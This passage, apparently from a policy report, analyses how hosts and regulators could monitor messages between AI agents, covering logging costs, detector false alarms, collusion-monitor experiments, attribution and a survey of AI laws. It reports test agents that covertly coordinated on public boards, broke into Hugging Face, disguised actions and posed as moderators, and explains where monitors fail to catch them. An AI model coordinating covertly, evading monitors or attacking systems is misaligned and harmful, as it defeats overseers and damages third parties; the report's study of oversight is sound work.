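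The bill comes to about $300 a transcript. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in these tests, and reading 20,000 transcripts equally closely would cost about $6 million. A routine check would be much cheaper, because it would not need all the work the investigators did, which included twelve searches of the full set and many follow-ups. But a volunteer wiki could not afford even a hundredth of the $6 million.

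### The cost of logging and live checks

In *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take*, Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) describe a bank whose agents sign up new clients by verifying identities and pulling credit histories. They argue that if the bank logged every model call, reasoning step and tool call, the cost of keeping and processing the records would become impractical. The bank would also lack some records, because other companies hold them and don't share them.

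Storing the transcripts probably accounts for less of that cost than having a model read them. A transcript of five million tokens takes up roughly 20 megabytes, so 1,300 of them would fit on a cheap memory stick. To let the investigators finish the reading in time, OpenAI raised their limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute.

Checking messages live also takes computing power. Srikumar and Nguyen cite Anthropic's "constitutional classifiers", programs that check a model's output for violations of the company's policies. They report that an early version added 23% to the cost of running the model. Anthropic has since cut that to about 1% by running a light check on everything and a more expensive one only on the small share that looks risky.

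That mainly helps developers, because the 1% is measured against the cost of running the model, which they already pay. DseWiki runs no model, so its operator would have to pay for every check separately, as would a cloud provider that only rents out machines. The classifiers also have an easier task than a host would, because they look for rule-breaking in one model's output rather than for an agreement between two agents.

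Someone also has to review the alerts. According to Srikumar and Nguyen, security analysts already face thousands of alerts a day, many of them false, and 71% of people in security operations centres experience burnout. They recommend monitoring most heavily where a mistake would do the most harm. They also point to sampling, which network engineers use when they log, say, one packet of data in every 1,000.

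Sampling would work much better for finding boards than for finding individual messages. Agents made about 13,000 edits to DseWiki in one week of June, so a host that looked at one edit in 1,000 would have seen about 13. The wiki had averaged two edits a year, so those 13 would have been enough to raise suspicion. But a host sampling at that rate would almost certainly miss a single message containing a stolen password.

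### Ten thousand false alarms

Suppose that agents send 10 million messages a day through a large host and that 100 of them are harmful. Suppose also that the host's detector catches 90% of the harmful messages and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. Each day it flags 90 harmful messages and about 10,000 harmless ones, so fewer than one in a hundred alarms is genuine. If a reviewer spends five minutes on each alarm, the host needs about 840 hours of review a day, or about 105 people working eight-hour shifts.

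This happens even with a good detector because harmful messages are so rare. For half of the alarms to be genuine, the detector could wrongly flag only about one harmless message in 110,000.

Now suppose the host judges whole pages, channels and folders instead of single messages. Agents write in 100,000 of them, and one is a harmful board. At the same false-alarm rate, the host gets about 100 false alarms a day, which one person could check at five minutes each. A board takes longer to read than a message, but even at half an hour each, the host would need only six or seven reviewers.

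Judging boards instead of individual messages does not raise the proportion of alarms that are genuine, because one harmful board in 100,000 is as rare as 100 harmful messages in 10 million. But the host makes 100,000 judgements a day instead of 10 million, so it has less work and far fewer chances to be wrong.

Each judgement can also be more reliable, because a board offers more evidence than a single message. In this example the average place receives 100 messages a day. If all the harmful messages are on one board, the message detector flags about 90 of them there, while an ordinary place gets a false flag about once in ten days. If the host ignored any place with fewer than three flags in a day, and the errors were independent, it would have only about 15 false alarms a day. In practice the errors would cluster, since a forum about computer security would set off the detector constantly.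 But a reviewer who has checked that forum once does not need to repeat the full check each day.

Judging whole places also has weaknesses. If the detector misses one board in ten, it misses every message on that board. Harmful messages scattered across 100 places would leave no pattern, and two agents that negotiate directly may exchange ten messages and never use a board. The host also has to know where agents are writing. OpenAI had not meant its package store to carry messages, but when its staff cleared the store on 20 July, they disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages, according to OpenAI's technical report. A host's records may therefore list hundreds of places for what looks like one board.

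### How detectors did on real messages

The searches that Wijk and colleagues ran give some idea of error rates in practice. One search, for agents that had considered warning a human about what was going on, returned ten results, of which between three and six were real. Another, for automatic messages about how the test was scored, returned 351 entries, and they expect that most of these are wrong. They could tolerate the errors because they were looking for examples to check by hand. A host that blocked accounts on the same evidence would block many by mistake.

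Simple word filters can also miss relevant messages. Murtuza (2026), in *Quantifying Collusion Among Autonomous LLM Agents*, analysed the published logs of the German wiki and first searched for communication between agents with words such as "message", "send" and "reply". This filter found 33 of 13,692 posts. After reading some of the posts, he found that the agents used their own vocabulary. They wrote "relay", numbered the rounds of their task and signed off with their names. A filter based on this vocabulary found 4,320 posts, almost a third of the total.

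The second filter was much better, but Murtuza could build it only because he had the agents' posts to work from. It might find nothing on a board where agents had a different task. He checked 132 of the posts it flagged, and each contained at least one of the stronger terms. This is some evidence that the filter raises few false alarms, but it doesn't show how many posts the filter missed.

OpenAI has tested its "auto-review" system, in which a second model checks risky actions before they happen, on agents from the Hugging Face attack. The company says the system would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run it tested. It does not say how often the system flags harmless actions, so nobody outside the company can repeat the calculation above for this system. Agents can also disguise what they write or falsify their records, so a detector will probably do worse against agents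 that are trying to evade it.

### Experiments on detecting coordination

Some harm, such as the three cable suppliers' matching prices, doesn't appear in any single message. Researchers have therefore started to test whether a monitor can detect coordination.

The best result so far comes from a simulated auction in *Beyond the Transcript* (2026). Some bidding agents formed a cartel and coordinated privately, partly in ways that do not show up in a transcript. The monitor looked for unusual patterns in the models' internal states and estimated how much each private exchange changed an agent's next bid. When all the agents ran on the same model, the monitor's AUROC was 0.993. AUROC is the chance that a monitor ranks a random case of collusion above a random honest case, so guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect monitor would score 1. With agents built on different models, the score fell to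 0.854. In larger auctions, with up to 100 bidders on the same model, it was at least 0.917.

These scores would be less useful in practice than they sound. Suppose a host ranks 100,000 groups of agents by suspicion, and one group is colluding. On average, about 700 honest groups would rank above the colluding one with a score of 0.993, and about 14,600 with a score of 0.854. The lower score is more relevant to open groups, where agents from different developers meet.

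The monitor also needs access to the models' internal states. A developer has this access for its own models, and so does a cloud provider that runs an open model for customers, but a marketplace or a wiki has only the text. In the brake cable sale, two competing developers would have to give the same monitor access to their models. Partial access would help less. When the experiment raised the share of agents open to inspection from a quarter to three quarters, its measure of how far bids returned to normal improved by 58.3 percentage points.

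*What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (November 2026) proposes a test closer to what a host would face. A group of agents discusses a decision in public for four rounds and then votes. In some groups, two or more agents share a private channel hidden from the monitor and try to steer the vote. The monitor scores every agent in every round. The main measure is how much collusion it detects at a rate of one false alarm per 100 honest groups and, where there is enough data, one per 1,000.

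Many of the honest groups behave in ways that resemble collusion. In some, agents use a private channel for legitimate coordination. In others, agents refuse instructions to collude, openly say which option they prefer, or all favour the same option because it is cheaper. A host would routinely see such cases. For instance, two purchasing agents from the same bicycle maker can legitimately confer in private before they bid. If the test left out these groups, a monitor that had learned to detect private channels rather than collusion would do well and then report honest firms.

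The test also separates attempts from successes, and alarms before the vote from alarms after it. A monitor that raises an alarm after the vote has more evidence but can no longer prevent the result. Even the stricter of the two false-alarm rates would produce about 100 false alarms a day for a host with 100,000 groups. A large marketplace could handle that many, but each would wrongly accuse a customer.

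Metadata alone may not reveal coordination either. Murtuza tested whether edits to the same page of the German wiki within a short time came from different agents more often than chance would predict. After correcting an error in his analysis, he found that edits close together in time tended to come from the same agent. He had initially removed every pair of edits by the same agent, so all 2,286,667 remaining pairs had to come from different agents. This made the first result look like strong evidence of coordination, since chance alone would produce one at least that extreme only about once in 2,000 tries.

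The agents on the wiki clearly cooperated, because they said so in their posts, but the timing of their edits didn't show it. A host that kept only metadata would have noticed the flood, but would not have learned from this test that the agents were working together. The test also depends largely on names the agents chose for themselves, so an agent that used several names would have distorted the result.

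### Whose agents wrote the messages

A host can sometimes trace a network address to a cloud provider but not to the customer using it, as with the Azure addresses on the German wiki. In the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's agents broke into a machine that another organisation had rented from Modal, a cloud provider, and some of the attack traffic came through it. A host that blocked or reported that machine's address would have acted against another victim of the agents.

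Login details are better evidence, but only if each user has their own. OpenAI had given many of its agents the same login for the package store, so the login could not show which agent had left a message. The company removed the shared login from new work in early July.

The names agents give themselves prove very little about who sent a message. On OpenAI's board, any agent could post under any name, and on 13 July one accidentally posted under another's name and set off an action it had not intended. Agents then began signing their messages cryptographically. By the end of that day, 19 agents had published keys and signed 429 messages, less than 1% of the total. Signatures could show that two messages came from the holder of the same key, but not which company was responsible for the agent.

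The names were nevertheless more reliable than the investigators had expected. When Wijk and colleagues compared the board with the nearly complete set of transcripts, they found that a name usually belonged to one agent. They traced 93 of 100 randomly chosen messages to the exact action that had produced them, identified the likely author of six more, and could not place the last one. With the smaller set of transcripts, they had been able to identify the writer of only three of 15 messages about the attack, although OpenAI later identified six. Combining two sets of records can therefore establish who wrote a message, but only if both are nearly complete.

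Two companies can sometimes do this with much less data. OpenAI first contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, the day after the break-in became public, to ask as a customer whether its data was affected. Neither company realised that OpenAI's agents were responsible. On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face login details among files that its agents had stored with a third company. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of these logins because of the attack. Its investigators had also found the name of OpenAI's package server and the same outside storage account.

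The companies made the link within a day by comparing a few logins, a server name and an account. Neither had to hand over its full logs or its customers' messages. This is encouraging for small-scale cross-platform monitoring, but it worked because both companies were already investigating and knew what to compare. They had missed the connection when they were in contact three days earlier.

Matching whole logs is harder, even when they come from one host. The German wiki's records list deletions in one file and edits in another, and the two files write page names differently. When Murtuza first tried to match them, none of the 5,217 deletions matched an edit, and his software gave no warning. After he corrected the names, 3,969 matched. OpenAI's transcripts did not record when each action took place, so the investigators estimated the times from moments when an agent happened to check the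 clock. Their estimates were usually within a minute, but one was about nine hours off. Hosts could avoid much of this trouble with little effort by recording exact times and using the same names throughout.

### What an earlier check could have changed

The table uses the times OpenAI's report gives for the main events in July to compare different speeds of monitoring. It shows how long before or after the start of the break-in at Hugging Face, at 04:38 on 11 July, somebody would have known about each event, assuming that a check recognises the event for what it is. All times are in UTC.

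| What happened | Alert within an hour | Review every midnight | Review on Monday 13 July |
|---|---|---|---|
| First messages on the rebuilt store, 8 July, 16:01 | About 60 hours before | About 53 hours before | Nearly two days after |
| Login details posted, 10 July, 09:41 | About 18 hours before | Under five hours before | Nearly two days after |
| Break-in begins, 11 July, 04:38 | One hour after | About 19 hours after | Nearly two days after |

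A daily review would have been fast enough to prevent the attack if it had caught the early messages. It would not have prevented everything, since agents had found a general way to cheat on the test within four hours, according to Wijk and colleagues. Speed mattered much more once the break-in had begun. An alert an hour after it began would still have come about ten hours before agents first ran their own commands on Hugging Face's servers, but by midnight they had been running commands for almost eight hours.

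Hugging Face had much less time than OpenAI. An agent uploaded a booby-trapped dataset at 04:35, and three minutes later one of Hugging Face's servers returned confidential information. No reviewer could have stepped in that quickly. The company would have needed software that blocked the upload automatically. False alarms are more serious with automatic blocking because each one stops a harmless message, which would happen about 10,000 times a day in the earlier example.

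The table also assumes that somebody acts on the alert, which OpenAI's staff did not do in June. According to OpenAI's own account, an internal team saw an agent using the message board around 26 May, and the staff who let the test continue after the June alert had also found the board. In early July, the managers responsible for handling incidents still did not know about the board, or did not grasp its importance. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to act on several warnings as well as a failure to notice some.

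OpenAI has since deployed a monitoring system that reads agents' chains of thought, and says it would have alerted the company's security team more than a day before the break-in. This is plausible, because agents discussed the board openly in their reasoning. But OpenAI made the claim after studying the attack in detail, and it has not published the system's false-alarm rate. A host could not use this method, because it does not have the agents' reasoning.

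OpenAI's new rules for responding to alerts may matter more than the software. The company aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of the system detecting something worrying. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are supposed to pause the work. Under that rule, the staff who investigated the June alert would probably have had to stop the test. The rule is practical for a developer that can restart a test the next day, but a cloud provider that paused a customer's business every time it was unsure would soon lose customers.

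Later review can't undo an attack, but it can help prevent the next one if it finds the cause. OpenAI's review in early July found only part of it. After the overload, staff found that agents had taken control of the package store. Staff rebuilt the store and closed the security holes they knew about, but they treated the problem as a break-in and did not deal with the agents' habit of using shared places to contact each other. The rebuilt store came online early on 6 July, and within two days agents had used it to reach the internet again.

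Later review may be the only kind a small host can afford, and it can still limit the damage. Murtuza found that after a moderator deleted a page of the German wiki, activity on that page fell sharply, and he could link only 62 new versions of pages to particular deletions. The agents mostly seem to have written elsewhere on the wiki, so deleting a page protected only that page.

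## What AI laws and official guidance require so far

A hosting provider that reviews agents' posts mostly does so by choice, because AI laws put duties on the companies that build or use AI, and official guidance on agents addresses the same companies. Some of these rules require logs that may include messages between agents, but whoever runs the agent keeps the logs. China comes closest to an exception, because its general internet laws already require hosts to deal with what users post.

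### How the EU AI Act treats agents and hosts

The EU AI Act does not define "agent", which Nannini and colleagues describe as a deliberate choice. The Act regulates AI systems according to what they do, and agents meet its definition of an AI system regardless of how they are built. Separate rules apply to the underlying model, so one company may be responsible for the model and another for the agent.

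Under the AI Act, the company that puts an AI system on the market is its "provider". An organisation that uses the system in its work is a "deployer", which is close to what this field calls an operator. Renting out machines or storing text doesn't make a company either of these. For example, under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models, a developer that uploads a model to somebody else's online repository is the provider, rather than the repository's owner. The Act also leaves unchanged the Digital Services Act's rules for hosts, including the ban on general monitoring.

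The Act's heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, and whether an agent is high-risk depends largely on its job. An agent that ranks job applicants is high-risk, but one that buys brake cables isn't, and neither are most agents that trade goods, answer customers or write software. The Act also exempts research and testing before a product goes on the market, unless the company tests it in real-world conditions. OpenAI could argue that this exemption covers its agents on the German wiki because they were in training, and a regulator could reply that using a live public website counts as testing in real-world conditions.

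### Logs and oversight for high-risk agents

Suppose the bicycle maker needs a mechanic. It licenses a recruitment agent from a software company and runs it on a machine at Cloud A. The agent ranks the applicants and messages a college's agent to confirm one applicant's certificate.

Article 12 of the Act requires the software company to build the agent so that it automatically records events throughout its life. The log must help people identify risks, check how the agent performs after sale and monitor it in use. The article does not mention messages to other agents or require their full text. A careful provider would still log the college's answer, because the applicant could miss out on the job if it is wrong.

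The software company and the bicycle maker must each keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless another law, particularly data protection law, requires something else. Cloud A probably has no duty of its own to keep the log, even if it is stored on Cloud A's disks, because the customer controls it. Cloud A would have that duty if it had sold the recruitment agent itself. The college's agent only confirms certificates, so it probably isn't high-risk. If it isn't, the Act requires logs only of the recruitment agent's side of the exchange, not the college's.

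Six months is a fairly useful minimum for keeping logs. Nightingale published its report on RubyGems four months after the flood of packages, when logs kept for six months would still have been available.

Article 14, on human oversight, requires the provider to design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, notice odd behaviour, override its output and stop it. The bicycle maker must assign trained people to do this and tell the provider and the authorities about serious incidents. The people it assigns would oversee its own agent but have no right to look at the college's.

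Article 72 is the part of the Act that comes closest to monitoring between agents. It requires the provider to collect and analyse data on how a system performs after sale, including, where relevant, how it interacts with other AI systems. Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA, has published a guide to this duty. According to Mondaq's *AESIA's Specialised Technical Guides*, a provider following it would turn data from the system into indicators and set up automatic alerts for when they change. These alerts might show the software company that its agent had begun to accept every answer from colleges' agents without checking. The company would have to rely on its own product's data, because Article 72 gives it no access to anyone else's.

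A cloud provider can also take on some of this work through a contract. Article 25 requires the provider of a high-risk system to have written agreements with the companies whose tools or services it builds into the system. These agreements must specify the information and technical access the system's provider needs. If the recruitment agent depended on Cloud A's managed gateway, the software company might ask for the gateway's logs in its agreement. Cloud A would then have to supply the logs for that agent, but it would not have to inspect anyone else's traffic.

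### When the high-risk duties begin

These duties do not apply yet. An amending law, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), postponed them a few days before most were due to start in August. National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices.

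According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital omnibus on AI has been published*, the Omnibus also clarified the grace period for systems already on the market. Broadly, the duties will apply to those systems only if their makers later change the design significantly, although systems for public authorities have a separate deadline. A recruitment agent that goes on sale in 2027 could therefore be exempt from the logging rules at first, but probably not for long, because companies often redesign AI products.

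Providers also lack detailed instructions. Nannini and colleagues report that most of the technical standards that are meant to explain the duties, including the one on logging and oversight, were still working drafts in early 2026. The standards bodies hoped to finish them by the end of the year. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, had published no guidance specifically on agents.

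Nannini and colleagues also conclude that a high-risk agent cannot meet the Act's requirements if its behaviour drifts in ways that nobody can trace. Messages from other agents may change an agent's behaviour. If the conclusion is right, a provider would need records of those messages to trace the change, which is a stronger reason to log them than anything Article 12 expressly requires.

### A mark that hosts could look for

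Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, already in force, requires providers of AI that generates text, images, sound or video to mark the output in a form that software can detect. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a summary by Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, gives 2 December 2026 as the deadline for systems that were on the market before August 2026. The rule requires nothing of hosts, but it might help them. For example, a wiki could hold marked posts for review without guessing whether a person wrote them.

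The mark would show only that AI produced the text, so the wiki's operators would still not know whose agent to complain about. Rewording a short text can also easily remove its mark. Text from an agent that its developer has never released would probably not need a mark, which would leave out most of the agents on the 2026 boards.

Article 50 also requires chatbots to tell people that they are dealing with AI, but it doesn't require agents to identify themselves to other agents.

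### The largest models and the Code of Practice

The AI Act's strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers of such models must assess and reduce the risks and, under Article 55, report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. These duties have applied since August 2025. A cloud provider has them only for models it develops itself.

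Developers can show that they comply by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document that the Commission published in July 2025. The Code is the EU text that deals most directly with agents working together. Its list of tendencies that can make a model dangerous includes collusion and conflict with other AI systems. A developer that signs the Code must consider these tendencies when assessing a model's systemic risks.

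A developer could do this by putting copies of a model in a simulated market and checking whether they fix prices. Once customers are using the developer's agents, the Code does not require the developer to log what its agents write to other companies' agents, or to help a host that finds those messages.

The Code also sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents, which act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* lists by type of harm:

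- two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach;
- ten days for a death;
- 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights.

The developer then updates the AI Office every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and files a final report within 60 days after that. It may report similar incidents together if it meets the deadline for the earliest one. OpenAI could cover several message boards in one report, which would save work but might make it harder to see what happened to each host.

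Signatories also agree to tell users and other third parties how to report incidents to them. Those instructions would have helped DseWiki's operator if he had known which developer to contact.

### OpenAI's reports to the AI Office

OpenAI has signed the whole Code, and it reported the German wiki case to the Commission. According to TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier confirmed this in September but would not say when the report had arrived. Outsiders therefore cannot judge whether OpenAI reported the case without undue delay.

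OpenAI may not have had to report the case. Thousands of unwanted edits on an almost inactive wiki are a nuisance to its operator but hardly serious harm to property. TNW notes that the Code sets no obvious deadline for reporting a model that misbehaves without measurable harm, and that Article 55 applies to models on the market, so it may not cover an unreleased one. OpenAI may have filed the report as a precaution.

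The Hugging Face attack fits the rules better, because a cyberattack on another company is one of the events the Code is meant to cover. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that OpenAI had to report the attack, which it did, but that similar incidents in future may escape the duty. One argument that the duty applied here is that an unreleased model did not act alone, since some of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also offers to customers. Article 55 would be harder to apply to an attack carried out entirely by unreleased models.

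Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. It can fine them for supplying incomplete information as well as for breaking the main rules. In late November, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. Its decisions in these cases could settle whether a message board that does little damage must be reported, probably sooner than a change in the law would.

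### Serious incidents that involve several agents

Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to a national authority. The harms that count are much the same as in the Code, and the usual deadline is 15 days after the provider becomes aware of the incident. DLA Piper (2025) notes that industry has criticised many terms in the definition of a serious incident as vague.

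The European Commission has issued draft guidance and a template for reporting serious AI incidents (*Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026) argue in *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* that the draft does not suit incidents involving several agents, because it assumes that one system causes an incident through one event.

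They argue that several systems can cause harm by reacting to each other even if none is faulty, as when German petrol stations' pricing programs pushed up prices. Harm can also build up over many events. In the "Flash Crash" of 2010, automated trading programs reacted to one another and cut the value of shares by nearly a trillion dollars within minutes. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that attackers had split a large cyberattack into small tasks that each looked harmless to its model, Claude. A form with one box for the system and one for the event would not suit either kind of harm well.

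The criticism of the draft is fair, but better guidance would not bring all of these examples under Article 73. Petrol pricing software isn't a high-risk system, and higher prices aren't on the list of harms. The attack with Claude involved a general-purpose model, so it falls under Article 55. The EU would have to amend the Act itself to cover price-fixing between agents.

The criticism matters more for infrastructure such as power grids, where AI used as a safety component is high-risk. If false data passes from one company's system to another's and causes a blackout, each provider could say that its own system worked correctly. The Act's definition includes systems that lead to harm "indirectly", which seems broad enough to cover both companies' systems. The final guidance could clarify this in a sentence or two.

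Fernández Ashman and colleagues also object that the draft gives outsiders, such as researchers and users, no organised way to report incidents. This is the gap that affects hosts most. The Act lets anyone with reason to think it has been breached complain to a national authority, but a wiki's operator may know only that strange pages keep appearing.

The Commission does not seem to have published its final guidance on Article 73 by the start of December 2026. It took comments on the draft until 7 November 2025, and Latham & Watkins expected the final version to apply from 2 August 2026. The guidance is now less urgent because the rules that decide which systems are high-risk apply later than planned. Article 73 still officially applies from August 2026, but it will probably have little practical effect before December 2027. The Commission therefore has time to add incidents that involve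 several agents. The guidance would not be binding, although Fernández Ashman and colleagues describe it as if it would be.

### State laws on frontier developers

In July 2025, only China and the EU required companies to report incidents involving general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). California (SB 53), New York (the RAISE Act) and Illinois (SB 315) have since passed laws for "frontier developers", the companies that train the most capable models. California's law has been in force since January 2026, and New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027.

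All three define a reportable "critical safety incident" in the same way. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) shows how narrow this definition is. Three of its four categories require actual harm, ranging from bodily injury to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. No message board found in 2026 came close to causing such harm.

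The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must happen outside a test designed to bring it out, and it must show a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena are unsure whether the agents in the Hugging Face attack deceived OpenAI or merely used every available means to finish their task. The condition about tests is arguably met, because the test was meant to measure hacking ability, not deception. They think the greater risk of catastrophe would be hardest to show, because the attack injured nobody and did limited financial damage.

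They wrote in July, a month before Wijk and colleagues reported that agents had disguised some of their actions. That report makes it easier to argue that the agents were deceptive, but it does little to show a greater risk of catastrophe. The German wiki case is weaker evidence still, because the agents that posed as moderators were deceiving the wiki's users, not OpenAI.

A developer that must report has to give the state little more than the date and a short summary. The laws do not require it to tell the owner of an affected website. They also place no duties on cloud providers or content hosts as such. For example, they can apply to Meta because it trains large models, but they give it no further duties for owning Moltbook.

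California lets members of the public report critical safety incidents to its Office of Emergency Services. A wiki's operator could file such a report, but the incident would have to meet the same narrow definition, and the operator would struggle to know whether a model has deceived its developer.

Arnold and Llerena want developers to report unexpected behaviour and security failures before they cause harm, including in unreleased models. A developer could send a simple notice first and the details later. They would also let governments warn companies that may be vulnerable. Some state laws restrict what an agency may share about a developer's internal use of its models, so an agency that learned of a board might not be allowed to warn the host. Lifting that restriction might help hosts more than a longer report would.

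### NIST's work on agent standards

The US has no federal law of this kind, only bills. NIST began its AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. The initiative supports industry standards and open protocols that let agents from different companies work together, and it funds or carries out research on agents' security and identity. NIST has also asked for public comments on how to secure agents, and on how organisations should identify their agents and control what they may do.

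NIST's standards are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them. The work on agent identity might still help hosts, because one common way to sign agents' requests would be cheaper for a small site to support than several competing ones. The initiative does not require anyone to store messages between agents or show them to a host.

### The six agencies' guidance

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) gives the most specific official advice on messages between agents. The Australian Signals Directorate wrote it with two US agencies, CISA and the National Security Agency, and the national cyber security centres of Canada, New Zealand and the UK. They published it on 1 May, about two weeks before OpenAI's agents began writing to each other in the package store.

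The agencies advise developers to build in "unified audit logs for all inter-agent interactions". Each agent should have its own cryptographic identity, and agents should verify each other before they exchange anything. The organisation should keep a registry of approved agents, regularly compare it with the agents that are running, and refuse access to any unregistered ones.

Organisations that run agents would monitor the agents' reasoning, tool use and output. They would use several independent monitoring systems so that they could check an agent's account of its actions against the system's records. Agents would run where they can't write to the logs, and a person would have to approve any request to delete records.

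Separate identities and protected logs would have helped OpenAI in July. A rule to log exchanges between agents might not have helped, because OpenAI believed its agents could not communicate.

The agencies acknowledge that full logs can be huge, repetitive and hard to search. They recommend storage methods that save space without losing critical information, but an organisation must then decide what is critical before anything has gone wrong. They also warn that tools may operate outside the area an organisation monitors. A public wiki that an agent uses as a notebook would be one such tool.

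The guidance is for organisations that design, sell or run agents. A cloud provider that sells a service for building agents would count as a vendor, but the guidance has no separate list of duties for companies that only rent out machines or store posts. The agencies encourage organisations to share information about threats with partners and governments. This would cover warning them about an attack, which involves sharing much less information than pooling logs of customers' messages.

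The agencies recommend using agents only for low-risk tasks that don't involve sensitive information. None of the advice is binding, but it may still affect what courts and regulators expect. Crowell & Moring's *American and Allied Cyber Agencies Issue First Joint Guidance* (2026) advises companies to keep records of how they have reduced the risks. In July the Australian Signals Directorate issued similar advice, which included live monitoring, alerts for unauthorised behaviour and ways to halt an agent.

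### Australia's standard for its own agencies

Australia has a more demanding requirement for its government agencies. Under statement AGT.8, in an addendum to the Australian Government's AI technical standard, agencies "must" continuously monitor individual agents and how they interact with their environment. Messages between agents are only among the things this monitoring "may include", so an agency could meet the requirement without reading any.

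Agencies also "should" set up a control tower, a central system that shows which agents are running, what they cost and where problems arise. Under a separate criterion, they should monitor the whole system, including outside companies' agents and tools. An agency can't do this alone if the records are on a supplier's machines, so it would probably require access to those records in its contract. The contract could then require a host to record what the agency's agents do, though the host would owe this only to the agency.

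The National AI Centre's *When AI agents interact* recommends that private organisations agree on safeguards and monitoring before their agents interact in a shared environment. This is practical for a marketplace with known members but not for a wiki that anyone can edit.

### Singapore, the UK and China

Singapore published a voluntary Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in January 2026. It covers organisations that deploy agents, whether built in-house or bought. It recommends that they limit what their agents can reach, make particular people responsible for them, and test and monitor them. It also recommends testing agents as a group, because several agents together can behave in ways that none does alone. A host has a role under the framework only if it deploys agents itself.

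The UK has no general AI law comparable to the EU's. UK regulators published a paper on agentic AI on 31 March 2026, but such a paper can't create new legal duties. Under the Online Safety Act, a host whose site is in scope must assess and reduce the risk of illegal content, including content that users post with automated tools. This duty could apply to agents that posted fraudulent offers, but it would not apply to agents that swapped test answers.

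China places more duties on hosts. Its Cybersecurity Law requires network operators, a term that includes most websites, to keep network logs for at least six months. Operators that find banned material among users' posts must stop it spreading, keep a record and tell the authorities. Since September 2025, platforms that distribute content must also check files for hidden marks showing that AI made them, and label the content for readers.

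These Chinese rules apply to a site where agents post, though none of them is specifically about messages between agents. If DseWiki had been in China, its operator would have had to keep logs and remove any banned material he found, but he would not have had to look for agents that were coordinating. Chinese rules may soon go further, since Crowell & Moring cite a new policy on agentic AI as one reason to expect stricter demands on companies.

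### What hosts must do now

No AI law or official guidance described here requires a hosting provider to monitor messages between agents just because it hosts them, or to pool its records with other hosts. A host has to do such work only if it also develops or runs AI, has promised to do it in a contract, or must follow general rules on security or illegal content.

This conclusion is most certain for the EU AI Act, the six agencies' guidance and Australia's standard. It is less certain for the three US states, because agencies there can still issue detailed rules, and least certain for Singapore, the UK and China, where a sector regulator may have imposed a narrower duty. The comparison does not cover South Korea or other countries with AI laws.

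| Jurisdiction and text | Standing | Who is covered | Messages between agents | What to log or monitor | Duty on a host as host |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU: AI Act, high-risk systems | Law; duties start December 2027 or August 2028 | Providers and deployers | Interaction with other AI systems, where relevant | Events, with logs kept at least six months; serious incidents | None |
| EU: AI Act, largest models | Law since August 2025 | Model developers | Not mentioned in the reporting duty | Serious incidents | None |
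| EU: Code of Practice | Voluntary | Developers that sign it | Collusion and conflict between AI systems, as sources of risk | Systemic risks and serious incidents | None |
| US: California, New York and Illinois | Law; New York's starts January 2027 | Frontier developers | Not mentioned in the definition of an incident | Critical safety incidents | None |
| US: NIST's initiative | Voluntary standards | Nobody is bound | Protocols and identity | No requirement | None |
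| Australia, Canada, New Zealand, UK and US: six agencies' guidance | Advice | Developers, vendors and operators | Yes, log all of them | Agents' reasoning, tool use, exchanges and output | None |
| Australia: statement AGT.8 | Standard for government | Government agencies | Optional | Agents, continuously | None, except by contract |
| Singapore: agentic AI framework | Voluntary | Organisations that deploy agents | Risks from several agents together | Agents, in tests and in use | None |
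| UK: regulators' paper | Not binding | Nobody is newly bound | No new duty | No new requirement | None from the paper; the Online Safety Act covers illegal content |
| China: cybersecurity and labelling rules | Law | Network operators and content platforms | Not specifically | Network logs for six months; marks on AI-made files | Yes, but not specific to agents |
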